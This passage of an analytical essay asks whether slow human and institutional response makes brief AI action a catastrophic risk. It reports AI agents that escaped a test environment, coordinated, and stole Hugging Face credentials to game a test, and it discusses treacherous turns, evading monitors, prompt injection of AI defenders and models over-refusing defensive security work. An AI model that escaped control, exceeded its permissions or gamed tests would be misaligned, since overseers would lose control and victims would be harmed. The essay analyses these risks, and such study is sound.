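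Some authorities act within hours. Exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall too far, and regulators can respond to a bank failure over a weekend. On Thursday, March 9, 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in California, and regulators closed it the next morning. On Sunday evening the US government announced that all depositors would have full access to their money on Monday, and they did.

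The officials acted faster than those who handled the Medicare email because they had better tools, not because they were cleverer. They could legally seize a failing bank without a court's permission, and they had a fund to draw on and staff who had closed hundreds of banks before. They also had a weekend to work in. Most withdrawals stop when banks close, so the harm could barely grow for more than two days. AI agents can keep acting through a weekend, so defenders don't get a similar pause.

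Prevention had also failed. Silicon Valley Bank was licensed and regularly examined, and its supervisors knew its weaknesses. The Federal Reserve's own review, published seven weeks after the collapse, found that the supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix those weaknesses in time.

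## Automatic defences that act without waiting for people

Defenders against AI agents can't count on a weekend's pause, but they can gain time by giving software standing authority to act. This is the main reply to the argument from speed. If most of the response time is spent waiting for a person, removing that person from the urgent step lets defenders move at machine speed too. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Warns of AI-Enabled Cyberthreats*, the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton recommends letting software isolate compromised machines, block malicious traffic and revoke suspicious access by itself, within thresholds that the organisation's leaders have approved.

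American stock exchanges have had an arrangement of this kind since 1988, so there is a long record by which to judge it.

### How a trading halt works

The halt for the whole American market, often called a circuit breaker, depends on one number. Every day the exchanges take the previous closing value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and calculate three triggers below it. If the index closed at 6,000, the next day's triggers are 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800. The investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* sets out the consequences:

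| Fall from the previous close | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. to the 4 p.m. close |
|---|---|---|
| 7 per cent | Trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 13 per cent | Trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 20 per cent | Trading stops for the day | Trading stops for the day |

When the index crosses a trigger, the exchanges receive automatic messages to stop trading. After 15 minutes they begin auctions to find new prices. Under a separate rule, trading in a single share stops for five minutes if its price reaches the edge of a band around its average over the last five minutes and stays there for 15 seconds.

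All four market-wide halts under the present rule came in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. On March 16, the index crossed the 7 per cent trigger at 9:30:01 a.m., one second after the market opened, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021). In each halt the exchanges promptly stopped trading in more than 9,000 stocks. But the Chicago exchange that trades futures on the index stopped futures trading manually, after its staff heard about the halt on a conference call. That took about a minute, during which some 4,400 contracts were traded.

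The exchanges write the circuit-breaker rules and the SEC approves them. The triggers have been revised several times, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022). The first version, adopted after the crash of October 1987, stopped trading for an hour if the Dow Jones index fell 250 points, then about 12 per cent. By 1996 share prices had risen so much that 250 points was only 4.5 per cent. The exchanges raised the triggers, but the market hit them in October 1997 after a fall that the industry thought too small to justify a halt. In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentages, starting at 10 per cent. In the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, prices fell 9 per cent and rebounded without reaching the first trigger, so in 2012 the exchanges lowered it to 7 per cent.

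A much shorter pause did help in the flash crash. Chicago's trading system automatically stopped the main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds, sooner than any committee could have ordered it to. The price then steadied and began to recover, according to the joint report that the SEC and the futures regulator published that year.

### Whether halts calm a market

The SEC concluded that the halts of 2020 had worked mechanically and had not harmed the market, but that the evidence on whether they calmed it was inconclusive. Three of the four came within minutes of the opening, when prices normally swing most, so trading might have settled anyway. The index also fell further after every halt, and on March 16 it reached 12.18 per cent below the previous close.

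Some economists worry that a trading halt can speed up the fall it is meant to interrupt. Traders who fear being unable to sell during a halt may sell before the trigger, which pushes the price towards it. This is called the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model that predicts the effect, then tests for it in trading data. The data covered S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020, according to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. Prices swung more widely and trading grew heavier as the market neared a trigger.

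Other studies, including the exchanges' own study of March 2020, found no rush to sell. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' global industry group, reports in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. Both bodies were assessing rules that exchanges run. Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, found that trading slowed as prices approached the threshold, whether or not the exchange had disclosed where it was. Bad news could also explain the findings of Chen and colleagues, because it both unsettles prices and drives them towards a trigger. Their model gives a reason to blame the trigger, but the data alone cannot separate the two explanations.

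China had a worse experience with the market-wide halt it introduced in January 2016, which had a first trigger at only 5 per cent. It stopped trading on two of its first four days, and the authorities soon abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the discovery of correct prices. Hui Chen told Vereckey that a country whose prices normally move a lot needs a wider trigger, because a tight one interferes with ordinary trading.

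Companies that set triggers for their own computers face the same choice, but with an opponent who is trying to evade the trigger. An intruder who learns that a program will cut him off for copying 100 files a minute can copy 99. He can also take the most valuable files in the first few seconds. A company can at least keep its triggers secret, which an exchange can't easily do because honest traders need to plan around them. But a company can stop only its own machines, while an exchange can stop every trader at once.

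### Cutting off machines and accounts

Automatic isolation usually relies on a sensor, a small program on each computer that reports activity to a central server. If the server detects a program encrypting thousands of files, for example, it makes the sensor block every network connection except the one to the security team. The computer keeps running, so investigators can examine it, but the intruder can no longer control it or use it to reach other machines. To cut off an account, the server blocks new sign-ins and cancels open sessions, because an intruder who has signed in may not need the password again. An analyst then checks the evidence and either lifts the block or starts cleaning up.

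Software can take narrow steps, such as isolating one laptop, within seconds when the evidence is clear, according to IT-Online. Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the software company Dariel, told the site that leaders might accept that one or two per cent of automatic actions will be mistakes that someone has to reverse. The figures for speed and errors are both practitioners' estimates, not test results, and there are few independent measurements of either.

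It would be very good if only 2 per cent of a program's lockouts were wrong. Suppose a company sees a million sign-ins a month, thieves make 100 of them, and the program locks out all 100. If it also locks out the user in one of every 1,000 honest sign-ins, it makes about 1,000 mistakes, and about 91 per cent of its lockouts are wrong. To keep that share at 2 per cent, it could lock out only two honest users a month.

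Isolation removes most of the decision lag but none of the detection lag, so it could have saved the hypothetical wholesaler's money but not its customer list. It also doesn't work on equipment that can't run a sensor, which is where the BRICKSTORM intruders hid.

### Responders with and without AI

AI can also shorten the work between an alarm and a decision, and several groups have measured by how much. The most rigorous study, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), compared analysts sorting suspicious emails with and without Microsoft's AI agent. Those with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of their time, and their verdicts were 77 per cent more accurate. They spent more time on the malicious emails and did not simply agree when the agent called an email malicious. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent.

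In *Beyond the Hype* (2025), the Cloud Security Alliance tested another company's product on simulated cases, and analysts finished them 45 to 61 per cent faster with AI. Evidence from 2026 comes from real work but has weaker comparisons. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that two doctoral students built while working as analysts in a university's security centre. The assistant gathered the evidence on an alert and drafted a report. The analysts who used it most saved an estimated 30 to 50 per cent of the time on each case, but use was voluntary, and the baseline was the analysts' own account of how long the work took by hand.

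Stellar Cyber, a security vendor, ran a 124-day trial with its customers and reported that its software saved each analyst 19 minutes per hour. Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* (2026) also reports that people agreed with the software's verdicts 99.7 per cent of the time. The company still has people review the verdicts, because one mistake could lead to a disaster.

All of these savings are in analysts' working time, so they do little for a company with no analyst on duty. If an alarm waits 15 hours for an analyst to arrive, cutting the analyst's work from 20 minutes to 10 makes the response about 1 per cent faster. The gain is much larger where analysts are at their desks and alarms are waiting in a queue.

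AI does less well when it has to run the whole response. *SecRespond* (2026) gave 23 leading models the disk contents and security alerts from ten compromised cloud machines and asked for a report and a repair plan. The models reliably found the problems flagged by the alerts but struggled to find intrusions that had triggered none. No model completely detected and repaired the damage on any machine. Planning can also be slow. The system in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) took 20 minutes on average to produce a five-action plan, about 40 times as long as some attacking agents needed to try something new.

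### Defenders whom the AI refused

Hugging Face detected the July intrusion with an alert-sorting system that ran on language models, then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials that the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company estimated that this took hours instead of the usual days. The analysis came too late to save the data, but the company used it to identify which credentials to replace.

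Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models for the analysis, which involved submitting large numbers of real attack commands. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell a responder from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Running it in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and check such a model before an incident, though it does not object to safeguards on commercial models.

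Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, tested three models on 2,390 requests that students had written while defending live systems in a national contest. The models refused 12.2 per cent of the requests overall, but 34.3 per cent of those to analyse malicious software and 43.8 per cent of those to strengthen a system's security settings. They refused 21.8 per cent of requests in which students said that they were authorised, compared with 11.6 per cent of the rest. When the researchers removed the claim of authorisation from those requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7 per cent.

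The refusal rates include vague answers as well as outright refusals, and they may not describe current models because the models tested date from 2024. Models still cannot check whether a user is authorised, and attackers also claim to be. A provider could check a customer's identity before an incident and relax the safeguards for that account.

### False alarms, provoked shutdowns and the Patriot

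An automatic defence that acts on a false alarm stops legitimate work as fast as it would have stopped an attack. An attacker can also trigger the defence deliberately. Many systems lock an account after several wrong passwords, so anyone who knows the staff's usernames can lock them all out. An AI defender gives attackers another way to do this, because it reads emails, logs and tickets that they may have written. Slankamenac warns that attackers can hide instructions in such text to push the agent towards a particular action, which might be cutting off a healthy server.

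Mistakes in an automatic defence spread as fast as the defence acts, as happened in July 2024 with a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software.

Such an error killed two British airmen on March 23, 2003, early in the Iraq war. The computer in a Patriot, an American air defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, classified their Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The British inquiry found that the computer's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad and that the plane's identification signal had probably failed.

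On April 2, another battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, describes how the computer showed a false track of an incoming missile. The commander ordered the launchers made ready but did not order anyone to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready.

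People were present both times. In the Tornado case a person approved the shot, but the crew had little to go on except the computer's classification. Bainbridge made a similar point, that a person cannot check a computer's decisions at the computer's pace. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board found in 2005 that the Patriot's operators had learned to trust its software, and that the design suited heavy missile attacks. During the war, the Patriots had nine Iraqi ballistic missiles to engage, while allied aircraft made about 41,000 flights. With so many friendly aircraft in view, even a tiny error rate was likely to lead to a death. Security programs lock out some honest users for the same reason, because they check so many of them, although those users can sign in again the next morning.

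### Flash war

Scharre worries more about two automatic forces facing each other, which could lead to what he calls a "flash war", after the flash crash. One side's machines misread a movement and respond, the other side's respond in turn, and the conflict escalates before any commander understands what started it. Neither side can test for this in advance, because each keeps its software secret from the other. Stock exchanges can halt all trading at once, but no outside authority can stop two rival militaries. Exchanges also introduced these halts after decades of experience with crashes, and states want to avoid the flash wars that would give them similar experience.

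Automatic weapons have not caused a flash war so far. Since around 1980, warships have carried guns that can fire on incoming missiles without a human order, and navies have used them as a last defence. A flash war also requires both sides to let their machines attack each other, or at least do something the opponent will take for an attack. Most automatic computer defences are safer because they only block access to the defender's own network, which threatens nobody. A program that broke into an attacker's server to disable it would be riskier, especially since agents often attack from machines that belong to another victim.

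Purely defensive systems could trigger each other even when nobody is attacking. Suppose a bank's program disconnects a payment company after an unusual burst of requests. The payment company's program treats the lost connection as a sign of attack and isolates its own servers, so shops that depend on both companies can't take cards. The disruption would have spread between organisations faster than their staff could telephone each other.

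### Authority graded by consequence

The usual answer to these risks is to let software act alone where a mistake is easy to undo, and to require a person where it is not. IT-Online quotes Slankamenac on this principle, which might work out as follows for a medium-sized company:

| Action | Undoing a mistake | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | Nothing to undo | The program |
| Isolating one laptop | Takes minutes | The program |
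| Suspending an administrator's account | May hold up other people's work | An analyst approves |
| Taking a payment platform offline | Restores the service, not the lost sales | A senior manager or named deputy |
| Deleting servers | May be impossible | The program has no permission to do it |

For the last row, Slankamenac recommends that the agent's account have no permission to delete anything, since a written instruction not to delete might fail. Banstola and colleagues went further and gave their assistant only tools that read information, so an error led only to a wasted investigation.

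Automatically isolating one laptop from the network is easy to undo, but isolating 5,000 at once shuts down the company. A company can let its program isolate up to, for example, five machines an hour without a person's approval. This limits the damage from a faulty rule or from an attacker who triggers the defence on purpose, but it also helps an intruder who can reach a sixth machine within the hour. A block can expire after an hour unless an analyst confirms it, much as a trading halt ends after 15 minutes, but if no analyst is available, an intruder may only have to wait out the hour.

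The rule depends on whether the defence can be undone, but it should also depend on whether the attack can. Disconnecting a hospital's network may delay someone's treatment, but leaving it connected may let a thief take patients' records, which can't be undone. If a person must approve the disconnection, the hospital accepts the risk of theft whenever nobody answers the phone. The hospital can avoid some of this by separating its treatment systems from the rest beforehand, so that a program can disconnect the office computers without affecting the wards.

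### Whether speed helps both sides equally

A defender and an attacker with the same AI would not gain the same amount, because their jobs differ. A defender has to cover every way in, while an attacker needs only one and loses little when its other attempts fail. A defender's mistakes also stop its own business. But defenders know their own network, can plant decoys in it and can prepare before the attack begins.

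Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reports on a contest in which 958 human teams and 120 teams using AI agents attempted 36 hacking challenges over 72 hours. About 73 per cent of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, against 46 per cent of the human teams. Among the best teams, those with AI were several times faster, although the best human team solved more challenges. Across all teams that solved at least one, the AI teams were slightly slower on average. Teams entered one category or the other, so the differences may partly reflect who signed up. Still, AI mainly sped up people who were already skilled, and the same is probably true for defenders.

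Noisy attacks are easier to defend against. A simple rule can catch the bursts of failed sign-ins that Microsoft described, even when no analyst is awake. To get past such a rule, the agent has to slow down, which gives people more time to respond. This is the best argument for automatic defences, because they don't need to stop every attack at machine speed if they can force attackers back to human speed. The argument fails against an agent that is both quick and quiet, such as one that signs in with a valid stolen key, copies a few secrets and leaves, because it can do all this without crossing a threshold that triggers the rule.

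Access to the strongest models could favour either attackers or defenders. Developers can give trusted defenders access first, but trusted users are not always defenders. *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn has brought Daybreak, OpenAI's cyber programme, into an exercise that trains people for offensive operations. Defenders who get early access keep their lead only until attackers get models of similar strength, by downloading open-weight ones or stealing access to commercial ones, as the ARTEX operators did. Early access also goes to organisations that a developer knows and trusts. A volunteer institute like DIVD would have to apply for it before an attack or own a machine powerful enough to run an open-weight model. Even Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, discovered only in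 the middle of its investigation that it needed an open-weight model.

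## Whether slow response makes brief AI action a catastrophic risk

Automatic defences win back some of the time that people lose, though not against an agent that is both quick and quiet. Such an agent might only copy a few passwords, or it might conceivably set off a disaster. The case for worrying about the disaster has three premises:

1. People and institutions respond more slowly than an AI system can act.
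2. Some brief actions start harm that keeps growing or that nobody can undo.
3. Some such harm could reach a catastrophic scale.

The conclusion is that a catastrophe doesn't require an AI system that acts on its own for long.

Where somebody has to read an alarm or give an order, the measured times support the premise that response is slow. Leaked secrets and emptied accounts support the premise that harm can last. But these premises alone don't establish that brief AI action is a catastrophic risk. An agent can leak a patient's diagnosis in a second, and nobody can undo the leak. Nobody could undo the deaths in a pandemic either, but that doesn't show that an agent could start one in a second. For the conclusion to follow, there must be at least one kind of harm that a brief action can start, that people can't respond to in time, and that ends in catastrophe.

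### How large a catastrophe

California's SB 53 sets a low threshold for catastrophe, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Brief events already cause losses on that scale. The insurer Parametrix estimated that CrowdStrike's faulty update, which was available for 78 minutes, cost America's 500 largest companies $5.4 billion, although the law might not count lost business as property damage.

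The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) sets much higher thresholds for harm from AI systems that seek power in ways their makers didn't intend. It counts the consequences as high-impact if the damage exceeds $1 trillion, and as an existential catastrophe if nearly all of humanity permanently loses power to such systems.

Carlsmith contrasts power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A power-seeking system would work against the people cleaning up after it. An agent that runs for six minutes can leave a hazard behind, but it can't hold on to power once it has stopped. To disempower humanity, it would have to leave behind something that keeps running, such as copies of itself on an unknown number of computers. Carlsmith gives such copies as an example of a failure that is hard to correct. It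 is therefore easier to see how brief action could cause great destruction than how it could permanently end human control.

In April 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 per cent. Those estimates cover systems that keep the power they gain, so they don't measure the chance that a brief action ends in catastrophe.

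### Hazards that need only a trigger

An AI system couldn't create most large hazards from nothing in a brief episode, because the physical processes involved take time. Carlsmith notes that a factory for advanced computer chips costs billions of dollars, and that some science needs laboratories, workers and experiments. Even a system that plans in seconds has to wait for concrete to set and cells to grow.

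Some hazards already exist, however, and need only a trigger. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system warned of five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five, and reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably caused the error. No AI system was involved, but a false signal lasting minutes could have contributed to a nuclear war because the missiles were already in place. An automatic response would have been more dangerous than Petrov's hesitation, so a slow response is sometimes safer.

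The argument applies less well to disease. Releasing a pathogen takes seconds, but making one takes weeks or more of laboratory work, during which a supplier or a colleague might notice. An epidemic also spreads slowly enough to give people time to respond, though they may not use it well. Health officials in Wuhan announced a cluster of pneumonia cases on December 31, 2019, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency 30 days later. The WHO estimates that the Covid-19 pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths by the end of 2021.

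The damage a brief AI action can set off depends on what is already in place, such as weapons on alert, a power grid near its limits or the same flaw in millions of computers. It also depends on whether the AI can access these systems, and most operators try to keep outsiders out.

### The record of past attacks

No brief computer attack has yet done lasting damage to a whole society. NotPetya probably came closest. On June 27, 2017, attackers whom the American and British governments later identified as the Russian military spread destructive code through the updates of a Ukrainian accounting program. It disabled banks, ministries and companies in Ukraine and then firms around the world. An American government estimate put the damage at more than $10 billion, but most victims were working again within days or weeks.

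One of those recoveries depended on luck. The shipping company Maersk had about 150 servers that controlled who could sign in to its network, and the code wiped all but one. A power cut in Ghana had taken that server offline before the attack. Maersk rebuilt the network from that server's copy of the data.

Thirty years without a catastrophic attack is also weaker evidence of low risk than it sounds. If the chance of an attack were 10 per cent a year, 30 years would still pass without one about four times in 100. The record therefore makes annual chances well above 10 per cent implausible, but we can't use it to tell 1 per cent from 0.01 per cent. And even if the annual chance has been only 0.1 per cent, fifty times as many attempts, each as likely to succeed as before, would raise it to about 5 per cent.

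Past attackers have also had reasons to hold back. Criminals need victims who can still pay, and governments fear retaliation. It is unclear whether AI agents would show similar restraint. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that read a message board, judged the hacking unethical and refused to join in. Another agent recognised that it had no permission to attack Hugging Face and paused. When a fellow agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated the post as authorisation.

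A human thief usually stops after getting what he came for. Most of the July agents already had the correct answer to their test, but believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

### Time to respond during a take-off

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered slow responses to a take-off, the passage from AI that matches human intelligence to AI that far exceeds it. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, gives his three take-off speeds as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). People can build new institutions during a slow take-off, but in a fast one they can rely only on what they prepared beforehand. Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020) quotes Bostrom's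 warning that "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost".

Bostrom's model of a take-off is

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

where optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the system itself supplies most of the effort, and its effort is proportional to its intelligence I, then dI/dt = cI/R, where R is the recalcitrance and c is a constant. While R stays the same, intelligence doubles every 0.69R/c. This is the kind of growth that makes a response's delay matter so much with a worm. If the system gets harder to improve as it gets smarter, R rises and the growth slows down.

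Bostrom measures how fast a system improves, while the argument about brief action concerns how long a system acts. A system could improve overnight and then act for years, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face needed no take-off. His conclusion about fast take-offs therefore can't establish that brief actions are catastrophic, but his point that only advance preparations can help when events move too fast for a response also applies to brief actions.

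*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues against a fast take-off and says Bostrom's case depends on one, because existing institutions would have time to interfere with a slower take-off. Carlsmith thinks serious risks can arise without a fast take-off, though a slower pace gives people more time to learn from failures. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the research group Forethought expects AI progress to leave little time for deliberation or slow trial and error, on timescales "far shorter than what human institutions are designed for". This time pressure applies to legislation as well as to alarms.

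### Preparation that defenders could notice

A brief attack may follow a long preparation, which gives defenders more time than the length of the attack suggests. *Superintelligence 8*, another guide in the series, describes Bostrom's account of a takeover, in which the AI prepares covertly before acting openly. During the preparation, it makes a long-term plan, behaves well and escapes human control if it needs to.

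In the July case, an agent left the first note on OpenAI's package server 60 days before the first theft from Hugging Face. A defender who watched only for the theft had 26 minutes before the agents shared the stolen credentials. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the theft had set off an alert immediately, a responder who took the full 30 minutes would have acted four minutes after the credentials were shared. OpenAI claims its present monitors would have given a day's warning, in which case 30 minutes would have been plenty.

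This helps only if the defender recognises the preparation. An internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board in late May, but the company still didn't recognise what this meant when the server failed in July. Bostrom also describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong enough. Until then, its preparation might be impossible to distinguish from good behaviour.

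An agent may also rely on preparation done by others. If one team spends a year writing an attack tool and publishes it, thousands of agents can use it within minutes of downloading it. The victims can't use that year to prepare unless they happen to follow the tool's development. The July agents shared preparation in a similar way through their message board, so no single agent had to act for long.

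### Slow adoption and resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic about how much time people have. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from a review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool widely is diffusion.

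Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be adopted slowly, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. An AI system would have to prove reliable in less critical work before anyone put it in charge of something important, and a system that misread its instructions dangerously would probably fail at that earlier stage.

Slow adoption is a good answer to the fear that somebody will soon hand a power grid to an unreliable agent. It is a weaker answer to the fear of intrusion by AI agents, which doesn't depend on the victim adopting AI. Nobody gave OpenAI's agents access to Hugging Face's servers, for example. Slow adoption can also hurt the defence. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that defenders can use AI too, but a hospital that takes ten years to trust an AI system with its controls may take as long to trust one with its security.

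They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm and recover from it. They prefer this to confining powerful AI to a few trusted companies, which could leave everyone exposed if one failed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives examples such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and planning responses to cyberattacks, and describes current efforts as "uneven and largely untested". Resilience may work, but there is little evidence that present measures would hold in a large emergency.

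Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, offer a more detailed scheme. They sort the possible responses to a harmful use of AI by what each one does:

- Avoiding makes the use less likely to happen.
- Defending keeps the use from causing harm.
- Remedying reduces the consequences after the harm has occurred.

The operator of a power grid could avoid an attack by keeping its control computers off the internet, defend against one with equipment that isolates a failing line, and remedy the damage by storing spare transformers. Keeping the computers offline works however fast the attacker is, but the isolating equipment has to act within seconds, without waiting for permission. Spare transformers will restore the electricity but can't reverse deaths during the blackout. For harm that is both fast and irreversible, people have to rely on avoidance and on defences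 that are already running.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure whether it works. They think this cycle is especially hard to complete for AI because the technology changes so quickly. OpenAI completed only part of the cycle when it repaired its package server in July, and agents were back on the internet within a day of the tests resuming.

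Rebuilding the server restored OpenAI's earlier setup but did not change what made the escape possible. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) describes a similar tension within resilience, between preserving an existing system and transforming it. An organisation that recovers well may have less reason to change, because each incident does it little harm.

### Whether small failures teach enough

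People may learn in time if small disasters come before large ones. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher Carlsmith quotes, expects that if AI progresses gradually, people should notice a serious problem well before it becomes catastrophic, and won't go on building systems that keep failing.

Carlsmith calls such early failures "warning shots" and wants them to happen while systems are still weak enough to control. He expects the worst incidents to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans. Nuclear accidents, for example, helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, probably by too much. He thinks corrections like these might well be enough to prevent a catastrophe, but gives three reasons why they might not be.

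A developer can notice a problem and still fail to fix it. If it penalises a system for lying, the system may learn only to avoid lies that the developer can detect. More capable systems are also better at predicting which misbehaviour people will catch. Suppose ten models in 100 would seize power if they could, and nine of them are clumsy enough to try it during testing. After the developer retrains those nine, the failures stop, but the most dangerous model remains undetected.

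Carlsmith also expects some companies and governments to use systems they know to be unsafe, for profit or because a rival is doing so. He compares this to climate change, which is still getting worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree about the problem in the 1980s. He admits that harm from AI could be much quicker and easier to trace to its cause, which might make people act sooner.

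People can't learn from a failure they never discover. The Medicare break-in happened three weeks before the theft from Hugging Face and could have been a warning, but OpenAI didn't know about it yet. Brief, quiet failures are the easiest to miss, so people probably learn most from conspicuous ones.

People may discover a failure and still change nothing. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the Hugging Face attack was new, and asks why it got through to policymakers when earlier attacks had not. Schneier thinks the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. If he is right, the political reaction depends partly on who caused the harm, and a severe incident at a trusted company might lead to less change than a mild one elsewhere.

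Institutions cannot learn from a catastrophe that destroys them, so people have to learn about harm on that scale from smaller incidents, which may differ from it in important ways.

### Competing readings of July 2026

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world, evidence that capable agents without proper safeguards can get around technical controls and do dangerous things that nobody ordered. Theo Bearman, who used to work on AI regulation for the British government, called it a "quintessential warning shot", according to Common Dreams. This reading is right only if the behaviour comes from something that other models share, not only from how OpenAI trained and tested this one. OpenAI's evidence is mixed. It attributes the behaviour to impossible tasks, rewards for cheating and earlier training in teamwork, some of which another company might avoid, but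 it also expects many models from other developers to reach similar abilities soon.

OpenAI's account also depends on its safeguards working. In a test it built after the incident, models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some cases when they ran with the instructions and controls that ChatGPT uses. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the July message board joined the attack, so a hundredfold reduction would still have left about seven. That number is only illustrative because the test measured something slightly different, but a single agent's note was enough to start the first message board.

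Gary Marcus, in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, points out that OpenAI had turned off protections that might have prevented the attack, and treats the result as a kind of upper bound on what could happen. He also takes some comfort that the agents were trying to cheat on a test and had not set themselves a larger goal. He still considers the attack a wake-up call because he doesn't expect developers to always keep protections on, and he thinks guardrails leak and people can strip them out of open-weight models.

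Other critics question OpenAI's motives. In Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, calls the episode "primarily a public-relations story". He thinks OpenAI advertises danger to make its technology look powerful and worth investing in. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, called the disclosure a public-relations announcement first and an admission of fault second. They may be right about OpenAI's motives, but the attack would be a mere publicity story only if OpenAI had invented or inflated the facts, and Hugging Face reported the intrusion five days before OpenAI admitted its part. Thickstun makes a stronger point when he says that the skill of finding security flaws can also strengthen systems, though this depends on defenders finding and fixing the flaws before attackers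 use them.

A commentary from the University of Sydney calls the attack a gross failure of security governance, not the emergence of a superintelligence. It warns that talk of an agent "going rogue" shifts blame from the company to the technology. OpenAI's own account supports much of this, since the company had monitors that read models' reasoning but did not run them on this test. But poor governance doesn't weaken the argument about brief action, which assumes that people and institutions respond slowly. A well-funded company's failure to use its own monitors is evidence for that assumption. To weaken the argument, the critics would have to show that a better-run company would reliably have stopped the agents.

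Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack*, reports that researchers found the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. That is reassuring about this attack, but it is reassuring about future attacks only if the agents behind them are just as noisy.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave the most alarming popular account in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (2026), writing that three secret AI civilisations rose and fell at OpenAI. The neuroscientist Anil Seth called this language dangerously misleading but agreed that companies need much better tests and sandboxes. Marcus quotes him with approval in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (2026). The argument about brief action doesn't depend on who is right, because the credentials were gone whether or not the agents formed anything like a society. The dispute matters more for predicting whether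 future agents would hide their preparations.

All these readings concern an attack that had little chance of becoming a catastrophe. Hugging Face hosts models and datasets and does not control weapons or power stations, and the agents were trying to get test answers. The case is good evidence of how slowly people recognise and stop an AI attack, but it provides almost no evidence about whether such an attack could reach anything that would trigger a catastrophe.

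In response to the attack, two members of Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, a 15-page bill aimed at models that escape their guardrails, according to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. A kill switch would have helped Hugging Face only if someone had known which agents to switch off, and nobody knew that for about nine days.
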